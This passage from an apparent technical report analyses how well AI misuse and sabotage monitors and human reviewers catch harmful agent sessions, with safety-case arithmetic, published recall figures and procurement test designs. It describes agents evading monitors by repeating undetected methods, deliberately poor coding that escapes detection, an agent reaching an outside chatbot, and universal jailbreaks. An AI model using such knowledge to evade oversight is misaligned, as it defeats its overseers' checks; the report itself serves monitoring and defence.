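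A vendor can't multiply two monitors' miss rates instead of testing the monitors together. If each monitor catches 29 of 29 attacks in its own test, the results support a claim of 90% recall for each monitor, but not 99% for the pair. The 99% claim needs a test of 299 attacks with none missed by both monitors, the same number of attacks a single monitor would have to catch to support that claim.

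### Reviewers as detectors

Human reviewers also have a recall and a false positive rate, and both can change with the contents of the queue. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the task imitated baggage screening, and that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates at work of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is surely not the only cause.

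*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things (d') didn't change reliably. Under the normal model, a reviewer who misses 7% of harmful sessions and wrongly escalates 7% of harmless ones has a d' of about 3.0. If that reviewer becomes cautious enough to miss 30% and d' stays the same, the false escalation rate falls to 0.8%. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and few studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

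The prevalence of harm among the alerts a reviewer sees equals the precision of those alerts. In the running example, a filter raises it from 1.8%, which is close to the 1% in Wolfe's experiment, to about 24%. The filter might therefore improve the reviewers' recall as well as save them time.

People who read transcripts may not behave like people who search images. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe classification experiments in which people got no feedback and shifted the other way, applying a category more loosely as it became rare. Judging whether a transcript is harmful is arguably closer to classification, and reviewers seldom learn quickly whether they were right. A company's reviewers could therefore escalate too much instead of too little, so it has to measure which they do.

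Some harm is hard to recognise no matter how common it is. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that human auditors had an AUC of 0.59 and would have a precision of about 1.6% if 1% of the research were sabotaged.

People can also stop responding to alarms when too many are false. In intensive care, 86% to 99.5% of the alarms from patient monitors are false, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, and nurses have to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that responding to alarms takes up 35% of nurses' working time and that only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response. In a survey described by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure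 on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* notes that the FDA has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, though it is unclear from that count how many resulted from fatigue.

In the invented example, 98.2% of the monitor's alerts are false, which is within the range for intensive care alarms. The comparison is loose because transcripts wait in a queue and don't sound an alarm. But a reviewer who has dismissed 50 alerts in a row may well skim the next one.

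Anthropic found that reviewers had made this kind of error in a different task. They had dismissed flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which left some of those environments in use for too long. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Reviewers who rely on AI summaries could also be swayed by the AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

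The rare-target effect is hard to fix. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. A company with spare reviewing time could therefore have a second person read each alert independently, and escalate the alert if either reader is worried. Two readers will miss some of the same cases, as two monitors do, so their combined miss rate will be higher than the product of their individual miss rates.

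### Delay between harm and detection

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. Their example is an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another 2.5 hours. A faster monitor would have shortened the total delay by at most 15 minutes.

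Other delays are much longer. Anthropic's reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, or within a few days when the model is newly deployed. The fourth incident in its security tests happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August.

How quickly a response must come depends on the harm. If half of the 12 sessions that the invented company's reviewers recognise have already sent customer data to a stranger, end-to-end recall for preventing that harm falls from 62% to 31%. The company should therefore state its recall with a deadline, for example 60% of harmful sessions caught within a week, 30% within a day and 5% within an hour. The weekly figure would be good enough for deciding which accounts to ban, but not for preventing irreversible harm.

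Delays also grow when many alerts arrive at once, which is when speed matters most. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to review at Anthropic's usual pace of about 50 transcripts a week. They accept that a company could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that it could work fast enough in a severe incident.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

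GovAI's 2026 study of offline monitoring concluded that outsiders can't assess the overall effectiveness of either company's system. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which covers the first monitor but not the filters after it. OpenAI's perfect score on employee reports also covers only the monitor. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring. It recommended that companies:

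1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
3. report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

The companies have since made the most progress on the first and fourth. Anthropic's August report gives sampling rates by type of traffic, but those rates are probably out of date, because the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents at the end of that month. OpenAI says it monitors "most" deployment settings. On timing, Anthropic has given its usual review period and OpenAI has given the timeline of the chatbot incident, but neither is a delay measured across a set of attacks.

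Pistillo and colleagues (November 2026) cite no figure from Anthropic or OpenAI for the second or third recommendation. Anthropic said it hadn't extensively evaluated its summarisation and human review steps, and OpenAI listed the reliability of its reviewers as future work.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The published figures don't show how many real alerts the automated steps in between discard. End-to-end recall could be close to the monitors' own if those steps keep nearly all the real alerts, but it is below 0.05% if they discard real alerts as readily as false ones.

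A company could measure end-to-end recall directly. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. If the invented company planted 300 flaws and its reviewers correctly escalated 185, its end-to-end recall on such flaws would be 62%, with a lower bound of about 57%. US airports already run similar tests by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows.

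The planted cases should be spread out, because they make harm less rare. If 50 of them reached the invented company's reviewers in one month, the harmful share of the filtered queue would rise from 24% to 58%, and the reviewers might do better than usual. Five a month would raise the share only to 30%. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate real detection, since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

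Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside assessors also examine how a company handled real flags in the past and whether its reviews came quickly enough to prevent harm. This can take a lot of time and money. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site reviewing the Hugging Face incident but needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

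## Stating detection targets in a safety case

The running example's end-to-end recall of 62% may be good enough for detecting spam but far too low for detecting the theft of a customer database. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much undetected harm the company can tolerate, and the company has to state and defend that amount in its safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began requiring operators of offshore installations to argue in writing that each one was safe. A safety case makes a claim, presents evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists what engineers call defeaters, which are possibilities that would invalidate the argument if true.

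One branch of the invented company's safety case might look like this:

- Claim: no more than ten harmful sessions a month go undetected.
- Evidence: reviewers correctly escalated 185 of 300 planted flaws, and past traffic suggests about 20 harmful sessions a month.
- Argument: the planted flaws resemble real attacks, so end-to-end recall is at least 57%. At most 43% of the 20 sessions, or 8.6 a month on average, therefore escape.
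- Doubts: real attackers may hide better than the planted flaws, and there may be more than 20 harmful sessions.

The argument depends on several numbers besides the monitor's error rate, so the claim can be false even if the error rate is correct. If the company actually has 40 harmful sessions a month, the monitor could miss about 17 of them at the same recall.

People who write safety cases tend to neglect reasons to doubt that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe.

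Safety cases also differ in how much they rely on the monitor. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treats the model's alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. A high miss rate weakens that argument less than it would weaken one in which the monitor is the only safeguard.

### Working back from tolerable harm

The number of harmful sessions that a company should expect to miss is

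expected undetected events = sessions × base rate × (1 − end-to-end recall)

For the invented company, this is 1,000,000 × 0.00002 × (1 − 0.62), or nearly eight a month. To set a target, the company starts from the number it can tolerate, T, and solves for recall:

required end-to-end recall = 1 − T / (sessions × base rate)

The last column below gives the smallest number of independent test attacks that would support each target at 95% confidence, if the company caught every one:

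| Tolerable undetected sessions | Required end-to-end recall | Test attacks, none missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a month | 75% | 11 |
| 1 a month | 95% | 59 |
| 1 a year | 99.6% | 718 |
| 1 in 100 years | 99.996% | About 72,000 |

The company monitors only 95% of its harmful sessions, so each month it misses one that never reaches the monitor. Every later step would have to be perfect for the company to meet even the second target. Buying a better monitor wouldn't help until the company closed this gap in coverage.

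The actual number of misses can also exceed the expected number. If the company expects to miss one harmful session a year, and misses are independent, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one in any given year. A company that can accept only a 1% chance per year needs the recall in the last row of the table. Testing for that recall takes 72,000 distinct attacks, which nobody is going to run, so the company has to reduce the number of dangerous sessions instead. Suppose it stops most agents from reaching the customer database, so that only one harmful session a year could steal it. A recall of 99% then gives the same 1% risk, and a test with 299 attacks can support that recall.

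The base rate is also hard to estimate, because the company sees only the sessions it catches. With 12 confirmed sessions a month, it misses about 7 if end-to-end recall is 62%, but 108 if recall is 10%. A low incident count is therefore reassuring only if recall is high.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with two models, and its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the flags were correct and the monitor's recall on Astra were 47% of its recall on Sol, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor, but a drop in recall that large seems unlikely in ordinary coding work, so at least part of the difference in flags probably reflects less misbehaviour by Astra.

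### Conditional claims about sabotage

For sabotage, the plausible base rates differ by a factor of millions, so the formula can give almost any answer. A developer can instead make a conditional claim that doesn't depend on the base rate, namely that if the model attempted a particular act of sabotage, the developer would catch it with probability R. The invented company might claim that if a coding agent planted a backdoor in the company's software, there is at least a 57% chance that a reviewer would escalate the session within a week. The claim has to name the act, the agent's access and the deadline.

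A conditional claim makes a record of no detections evidence about how many attempts occurred, though it doesn't show that the risk is low. Suppose the company catches no sabotage for a year, and attempts are independent. By the rule of three, the expected number of attempts that year was at most 3/R with 95% confidence, where R is the monitor's recall. With a recall of 62%, the limit is about five attempts, of which the company would miss about two. With a recall of 5%, the limit is 60 attempts, of which it would miss 57.

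Independence matters even more when one agent can try repeatedly. Suppose average recall is 50% and an agent makes five attempts:

| Chance of catching each attempt | All five escape | At least one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time, independently | 3% | 97% |
| 80% for half of all methods and 20% for the rest, and the agent repeats one method | 16% | 84% |
| 100% for half of all methods and 0% for the rest, and the agent repeats one method | 50% | 50% |

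In the last row, repeated attempts don't make detection more likely, because an agent that picks a method the monitor can't detect will escape every time. In general, if an agent repeats one method k times, its chance of escaping every time is the average of (1 − r)^k over all methods, where r is the monitor's recall on each method. That average is never below (1 − average recall)^k, so a developer who raises the average miss rate to the power of k has calculated the lowest chance of escape consistent with that average recall.

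The relevant column depends on the harm. An agent that slowly corrupts a research project needs to escape detection every time, because one catch would expose the work. An agent trying to copy a model's weights to an outside server needs to escape detection only once. For that agent, independent chances are the worst of the three cases, unless the first catch stops every copy of the agent. If it does, the risk is 50% in every row, because the agent succeeds only if its first attempt escapes detection.

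All three rows also assume that the agent picks its method without knowing which ones the monitor misses. If the monitor misses half of the methods and the agent knows which half, it escapes detection every time, and an average recall of 50% offers no protection. A safety case should therefore give recall for the worst known method as well as average recall.

### What carries over from safety engineering

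IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets in a similar form. It covers devices such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when pressure in a tank gets too high. For systems that have to act no more than about once a year, it defines four safety integrity levels by the average probability that the system fails when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Equivalent recall | Tests without failure needed to show the minimum |
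|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 90% to 99% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 99% to 99.9% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 99.9% to 99.99% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 99.99% to 99.999% | About 30,000 |

The target applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the valve, just as end-to-end recall does. The invented company fails 38% of the time, which is nowhere near the lowest level. Its monitor alone, at 10%, sits just outside it. (With 20 harmful sessions a month, the company would really fall under the standard's other mode, for systems that have to act often. That mode limits dangerous failures per hour.)

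Engineers have also studied the limits of testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered requirements such as one failure per billion hours (about 114,000 years), which regulators apply to critical aircraft systems. They showed that if software has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

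The result means that a monitor that catches 300 out of 300 test attacks has about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 300, if every recall was equally plausible before the test. The invented company meets 300 harmful sessions in 15 months, so a monitor with a perfect test score would still have about a 50% chance of missing at least one in that time, even if no attacker adapts.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as mathematical proof, a good development process, or several versions of a program written by separate teams, and concluded that none could support claims that extreme. Separate teams, for instance, tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could know they had such reliable software, not that it couldn't exist. Their criticism doesn't rule out modest claims, since a few hundred good tests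 can support a recall of 99%.

The comparison doesn't hold when an adversary chooses the failures. Engineers testing a pressure valve can estimate how often each dangerous condition will arise, test the valve on a representative sample, and expect a similar failure rate in use. An attacker looks for cases the monitor misses and repeats them, so the monitor's failure rate in use can be higher than in testing. Redundancy also loses much of its value, because two worn valves rarely jam at the same time, but an attacker can design one method to pass every layer.

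IEC 61508 applies these probabilities to random hardware failures. Systematic failures, such as software bugs, recur whenever the same conditions do, and the standard manages them mainly by requiring particular development methods. A missed attack is usually a systematic failure, so a developer that borrows the levels for a monitor's miss rate is using them where the standard relies on them least, and should present the result as a score on a named set of attacks.

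### The figures that developers publish

Developers have begun to publish more of the numbers that such claims need. In March 2026, OpenAI described a two-tier monitor for cyber misuse of GPT-5.4 Thinking without giving its recall. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed in April with recall on four test sets for sabotage and other misaligned behaviour, and the cards for GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September added more:

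| Model | Test set | Recall | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Staged sabotage in OpenAI's code | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | BashArena, a set of system administration tasks | 99.1% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Real transcripts with severe misbehaviour | 97.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | Real transcripts on the borderline of severe | 69% | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 | Difficult biology misuse cases | 94.8% | Not given |
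| GPT-5.6 | Difficult cyber misuse cases | 80.6% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Instructed attacks on a planted target | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Deliberately poor coding, when told to avoid detection | 2.1% | Drawn from 50 tasks, three samples each |

Although the last two rows come from different monitors and both describe a model acting on instructions, they show why a developer needs a separate conditional claim for each kind of act. An attack on a server leaves incriminating commands in the transcript, while deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake. Even when nobody told Astra to avoid detection, the first layer of the production monitor caught less than half of the deliberately poor coding. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if the model tried to hide it. This conditional claim is useful because readers then know not to rely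 on monitoring in that case.

The GPT-5.6 figures cover both tiers of a system that blocks answers automatically, so they are closer to end-to-end recall than the sabotage figures, which leave out human review. OpenAI built the tests from synthetic examples, real traffic that was borderline or plausibly high-risk, and cases that its investigators wanted the system to catch. These cases are harder than average, so recall on ordinary misuse may be higher. OpenAI gives no false positive rate, number of cases or confidence interval with these results. It does give an interval for Astra, which refuses 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%).

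OpenAI also reports recall separately for prompts and answers, which lets a reader estimate how much the two checks' misses overlap. For cyber misuse, recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on answers and 80.6% overall. If both checks ran on the same cases and either could raise the flag, checking the prompt added less than one percentage point to checking the answer, whereas independent misses would have given 95% overall. For biology, recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on answers and 94.8% overall. On the same assumptions, the second check helped there, but less than it would have with independent misses, which would have given about 99%.

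Anthropic's figures depend just as heavily on the test set. The score was perfect on synthetic transcripts, but the detection rate was about 0% against the METR tester's best strategy. The second result matters more for a safety case, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. If Anthropic samples its traffic at random, recall for each kind of traffic also can't exceed the sampling rate given in its August report.

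### Rewriting a weak claim

A busy reader could shorten the GPT-5.5 results to "the monitor catches 98% of severe misbehaviour". OpenAI published most of what a full claim needs:

| Part of the claim | Full version |
|---|---|
| Event | Misbehaviour that OpenAI labelled severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Unit of analysis | One transcript from internal use |
| Operating point | The monitor rates the transcript severity 3 or higher; false positive rate not given |
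| Result | 97.6% of 210 classifications, or 205, from 21 transcripts classified ten times each |
| Confidence bound | At most 87%, counting transcripts and not repeats |
| Steps covered | The monitor only, without human review |
| Assumption that would defeat it | The next case is of a kind that the monitor's prompt describes |

OpenAI later defined severity 3 as covering actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The 87% bound assumes a perfect score on 21 transcripts, so the real bound is a little lower. Treating all 210 classifications as independent would wrongly give about 95%. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it found the 21 transcripts. If the monitor found them, verification bias makes even 87% too high.

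OpenAI is one of the few developers to have tested the assumption in the last row. It took real examples, removed the matching category of misbehaviour from the monitor's prompt, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at severity 2 or above, but rated less than half at severity 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so the relevant recall for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour is the recall at severity 3, which is below 50%.

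A full claim in a safety case could read: "If an agent commits severe misbehaviour of a kind we have already described to the monitor, the monitor will send the transcript to reviewers at least 80% of the time. For a kind we have not described, we assume less than 50%." The 80% leaves a margin for error around a result of roughly one miss in 21 transcripts. If the invented company used this monitor, it would plan for the monitor to miss four of 20 familiar cases at that step, or more than ten of 20 unfamiliar ones. OpenAI was already developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings, which would be the right response to the doubt about unfamiliar cases.

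Such a claim also goes out of date as models change. GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer can't apply a figure from April to a model released in September.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks for something close to a safety case, though it doesn't use the term for the whole document. Signatories commit to:

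- define measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty about tests and safeguards
- estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, in numbers or in words
- use safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, for which the code gives monitoring and filtering as one example
- send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that justifies the decision to release it, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

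The last of these amounts to a list of defeaters. A signatory could meet it for a monitor by writing that the case fails if end-to-end recall on planted attacks drops below 57%, or if the number of harmful sessions exceeds 23 a month. (At 57% recall, 23 harmful sessions a month would mean about ten undetected ones, the limit in the invented company's claim.)

The code sets no minimum recall and no maximum false positive rate. That seems sensible for a rule covering many kinds of product, since the right figure depends on how much harm is tolerable and on the other safeguards. But it also lets a company satisfy the wording with a qualitative judgment that its monitoring is robust. The AI Office would have to ask for the test sets, the number of cases and the bounds to learn how well the evidence supports that judgment.

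### Publishing figures without helping attackers

OpenAI's system cards summarise a confidential safeguards report, and the company withholds the rest partly because it could help attackers. Some details clearly could, such as a list of the attacks a monitor missed, which would show attackers what to try, or the exact threshold, which would let them practise staying below it.

Some evidence suggests that telling a model about its sabotage monitor can also make the monitor less effective. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack. Its recall fell substantially when the prompt mentioned the monitor, even without any instruction to evade it. A monitor that also read the model's actions still caught every attack. Keeping the first monitor secret would have helped somewhat, but replacing it with the second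 is more effective.

The case for keeping error rates secret is much weaker. An attacker who learns that a monitor catches 80.6% of a test set doesn't learn which attacks are in the other 19.4%. The attacker learns even less from the number of test cases, the confidence interval and the false positive rate, but outsiders need these to tell a strong result from a lucky one. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold poor figures, and outsiders can't easily tell whether figures were withheld for that reason or for security.

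Whether to publish results by attack family and sampling rates by traffic type is harder to judge, because these figures are among the most informative for an outsider but also help an attacker find weak points. A developer could publish its lowest recall for any attack family without naming the family, and put the full breakdown in a confidential annex, along with the threshold, the monitor's prompt and the transcripts it missed. The EU code allows a similar split. The AI Office receives the full report, and any public summary may leave out details that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

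A confidential annex helps the public only if someone independent reads it and reports what they found. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. In every round of testing up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, and it expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. Real attackers would probably need longer because they don't get live feedback from the classifiers. Still, the 80.6% figure alone doesn't show how quickly skilled testers got through.

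Outside review can also be incomplete. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. OpenAI reports that a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. AISI also could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra during agentic tasks. Reviewers should therefore state publicly which version they tested, how many hours they spent, which checks they did not complete, and whether the developer's published figures match the annex.

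## Writing a procurement specification

Suppose the invented company writes "shall detect 100% of malicious use with negligible false positives" into its contract for a monitor. The vendor could never prove that it had complied, because no finite test can establish 100%. The company would struggle to prove a breach, because nobody has agreed what malicious use is or how many false positives are negligible. A clause that both sides could test might read:

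| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A harmful session is one in which the user or the agent commits or attempts an act listed in Annex A. Two reviewers who cannot see the monitor's output decide this independently, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Unit | Each session counts once, however many alerts it causes. |
| Traffic | The figures cover every agent session on the buyer's production service. The monitor uses only the inputs listed in Annex B. |
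| Flag | The monitor has flagged a session when an alert reaches the buyer's review queue. A crash, a timeout or a dismissal by an automated filter counts as a pass. |
| Threshold | The vendor fixes the version, prompt and threshold before the test. All the figures below apply to that version at that threshold. |
| Recall | In each of the five attack families in Annex C, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on recall is at least 90%. |
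| False positives | The one-sided 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is at most 0.018% of harmless sessions. |
| Time | A flag counts towards recall only if the alert arrives within 15 minutes of the first harmful action. |
| Validity | The results expire after three months, or earlier if an event in Annex D occurs. |

Annex D would list the retest triggers from the section on adaptive attackers, such as a change to the monitor's prompt.

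### The reasons for the numbers

The ceiling of 0.018% comes from the alert budget. Reviewers can read 200 alerts a month, and the ceiling allows 180 false alarms, which leaves room for all 20 harmful sessions. The company has to recalculate the ceiling as traffic grows. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) makes a similar point about live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. It recommends that British police keep the false alert rate at 0.1% or less in most scenarios, but notes that the number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people walk past.

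The 90% floor comes from the company's safety case, which allows ten undetected harmful sessions a month. If the company monitors 95% of harmful sessions and its reviewers recognise 80% of those they read, a monitor with 90% recall leaves about six a month undetected. Under the definition of a flag, a session that the vendor's own filter dismisses counts as a pass, so the 90% floor applies to the monitor and filter together.

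The 95% confidence level keeps the chance of accepting a monitor that fails to meet a limit to about one in twenty. A buyer worried about irreversible harm could require 99%, which would raise the smallest possible test from 29 attacks per family to 44.

The deadline covers only the delay that the vendor controls. The College of Policing likewise measures the time to an alert separately from the longer time officers need to assess it and act. A fifteen-minute deadline seems achievable, since OpenAI's monitor flagged the chatbot incident that quickly.

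The monitor in the running example would fail. Under the normal model, its recall is only 79% at a false positive rate of 0.018%, so no threshold satisfies both limits. The company could look for a better monitor, ask the vendor to add a filter that removes false alarms while keeping recall at 90% or higher, or hire enough people to read about 1,000 alerts a month and raise the false positive limit to 0.1%. It should decide before inviting bids, because vendors who read the specification closely won't bid if it contains a clause that no product can meet.

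### Precedents for stating the conditions

NIST's face recognition tests use the same format, a miss rate at a fixed false positive rate. For searches of a database of faces, NIST sets the false positive rate to 0.003 and compares the vendors' miss rates, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. For one-to-one comparisons, it allows one false match in a million. Biometric Update reports that an algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of true matches at that setting in one category and ranked 112th among more than 350 submissions. A vendor can't improve its rank by lowering its threshold, because the extra false matches would exceed the limit.

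NIST (2021) writes the miss rate for database searches as FNIR(N, R, T), a function of the number of people enrolled, the number of candidates examined and the threshold. A miss rate quoted without those three values is incomplete. The College of Policing treats NIST's results only as a starting point and advises police forces to measure the algorithm they use on realistic data.

Such conditions can make a large difference to error rates. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, tested NEC's face recognition software for the Metropolitan Police. Computer Weekly reported that, at the same threshold of 0.6, the software's chance of a false match was one in 6,000 with 10,000 faces on the watchlist and one in 60,000 with 1,000. Session length could have a similar effect on a monitor, so the traffic field has to describe the buyer's own service.

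Small changes in the threshold also mattered. Biometric Update reports that, with a watchlist of 178,000 images, the software made no false identifications at 0.64 or above and eight at 0.60 to 0.62. It made more at 0.58 and 0.56, and significantly more of them were of Black people. The laboratory found no significant bias between 0.60 and 0.62, but eight false identifications could reveal only a very large difference. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes a later test of fairness at three named thresholds and two watchlist sizes. A buyer could ask a monitor's vendor for results across a similar grid of conditions.

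An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for some groups. In *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, Quinn reports that the software that searches the UK's Police National Database has false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. If security firms ran 1% of the invented company's sessions and received all 180 permitted false alarms, the monitor would flag 1.8% of their sessions and still meet the overall ceiling. A company with such customers should set a separate ceiling for them.

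A buyer can borrow the EU AI Act's rules on declaring accuracy. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must give the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Most monitors of AI traffic probably fall outside the Act's high-risk class, but a contract can include the same duties.

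The articles don't prescribe a metric, and a declaration of "99.9% accuracy" is useless when harm is this rare. The buyer therefore has to specify recall and the false positive rate.

### The acceptance test

US federal agencies already have sensible rules about who supplies the test data. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies that evaluate an AI system independently to use data they have defined themselves. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. If the vendor does the testing instead, the agency must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. The UK Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes a similar purchase, in which the department chose a national face recognition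 algorithm partly by how bidders performed in its own test environment.

Before the test begins, the vendor gives the invented company the monitor's version, prompt and threshold, or a cryptographic hash of them that will reveal any later change. The company writes down how many cases it will test, how many errors it will allow, how it will handle disputed labels, and the only grounds it will accept for a rerun, such as a fault in the company's own equipment that someone reports before anyone sees the results.

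The sealed attack set contains 103 distinct attacks in each of the five families, 515 in total, and the monitor may miss up to five in each family. Someone with no tie to the vendor writes the attacks, and the vendor doesn't learn what the fifth family is. If the monitor runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every attack during the test and can keep a copy. The company should therefore run the monitor on its own systems if it can, an option that the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider. If it can't, it should mix the attacks with ordinary sessions and never reuse those attacks.

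A low false alarm count can't replace a test of how many targets a monitor misses. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, describes police cameras that scanned more than 500,000 faces on London's railways and produced one false match, but no arrests directly from facial recognition. That false match rate would satisfy almost any ceiling, but so would the rate of a system that never flagged anyone. To find out how many wanted people a system misses, the College of Policing tells forces to put known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist and count how often the system recognises them when they walk past.

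The third part is a random sample of the company's own recorded traffic, drawn from many customers. It lets the company reject a poor monitor with little effort, before connecting it to anything. In 100,000 sessions, a monitor exactly at the ceiling would raise about 18 false alarms, and one like the monitor in the running example would raise about 100. The company stops the test if it counts more than 25 false alarms, which has less than a 5% chance of happening with a monitor exactly at the ceiling.

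Reviewers need to read only the flagged sessions in the sample, so a test of false positives takes far less work than the sample size suggests.

The last part is a silent trial. For one month the new monitor scores all live traffic but blocks nothing, and its alerts go only to the people running the trial. The old monitor stays on, and the company acts on any real attack that the new one finds. To pass, the new monitor may raise at most 157 false alarms in the million sessions. Reviewers can stop reading at the 158th, so even if the monitor is very noisy, they won't have much more work than in a normal month. The trial also tests what recorded sessions can't, such as whether alerts arrive within 15 minutes at the busiest time of day and whether long sessions make the monitor time out.

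The limit of 157 assumes that false alarms are independent. If they came in groups of five, because one customer's odd codebase kept setting the monitor off, the limit would have to be 25 groups, or 125 false alarms.

### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict

A test can go wrong for either side. The buyer may accept a monitor that doesn't meet the specification, or the vendor may fail with one that does. The confidence level already limits the buyer's risk. The vendor's risk depends heavily on the size of the test, and it grows with each family that the monitor has to pass:

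| True recall in every family | Chance of passing all five with 61 attacks each, 2 misses allowed | With 103 attacks each, 5 misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 7% |
| 97% | 20% | 62% |
| 98% | 52% | 91% |
| 99% | 89% | Over 99% |

A monitor with 95% recall in every family exceeds the 90% floor, yet it would almost certainly fail either test. It would pass roughly three quarters of the time if the test used about 300 attacks per family and allowed 21 misses in each, but someone would have to write about 1,500 attacks. The company has to decide whether it would mind rejecting such a monitor.

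For false positives, larger tests are cheap. The smallest that can support the 0.018% ceiling is about 16,600 harmless sessions without a single false alarm, which is little more than half a day's traffic. Such a test would reject most of the monitors that the company wants:

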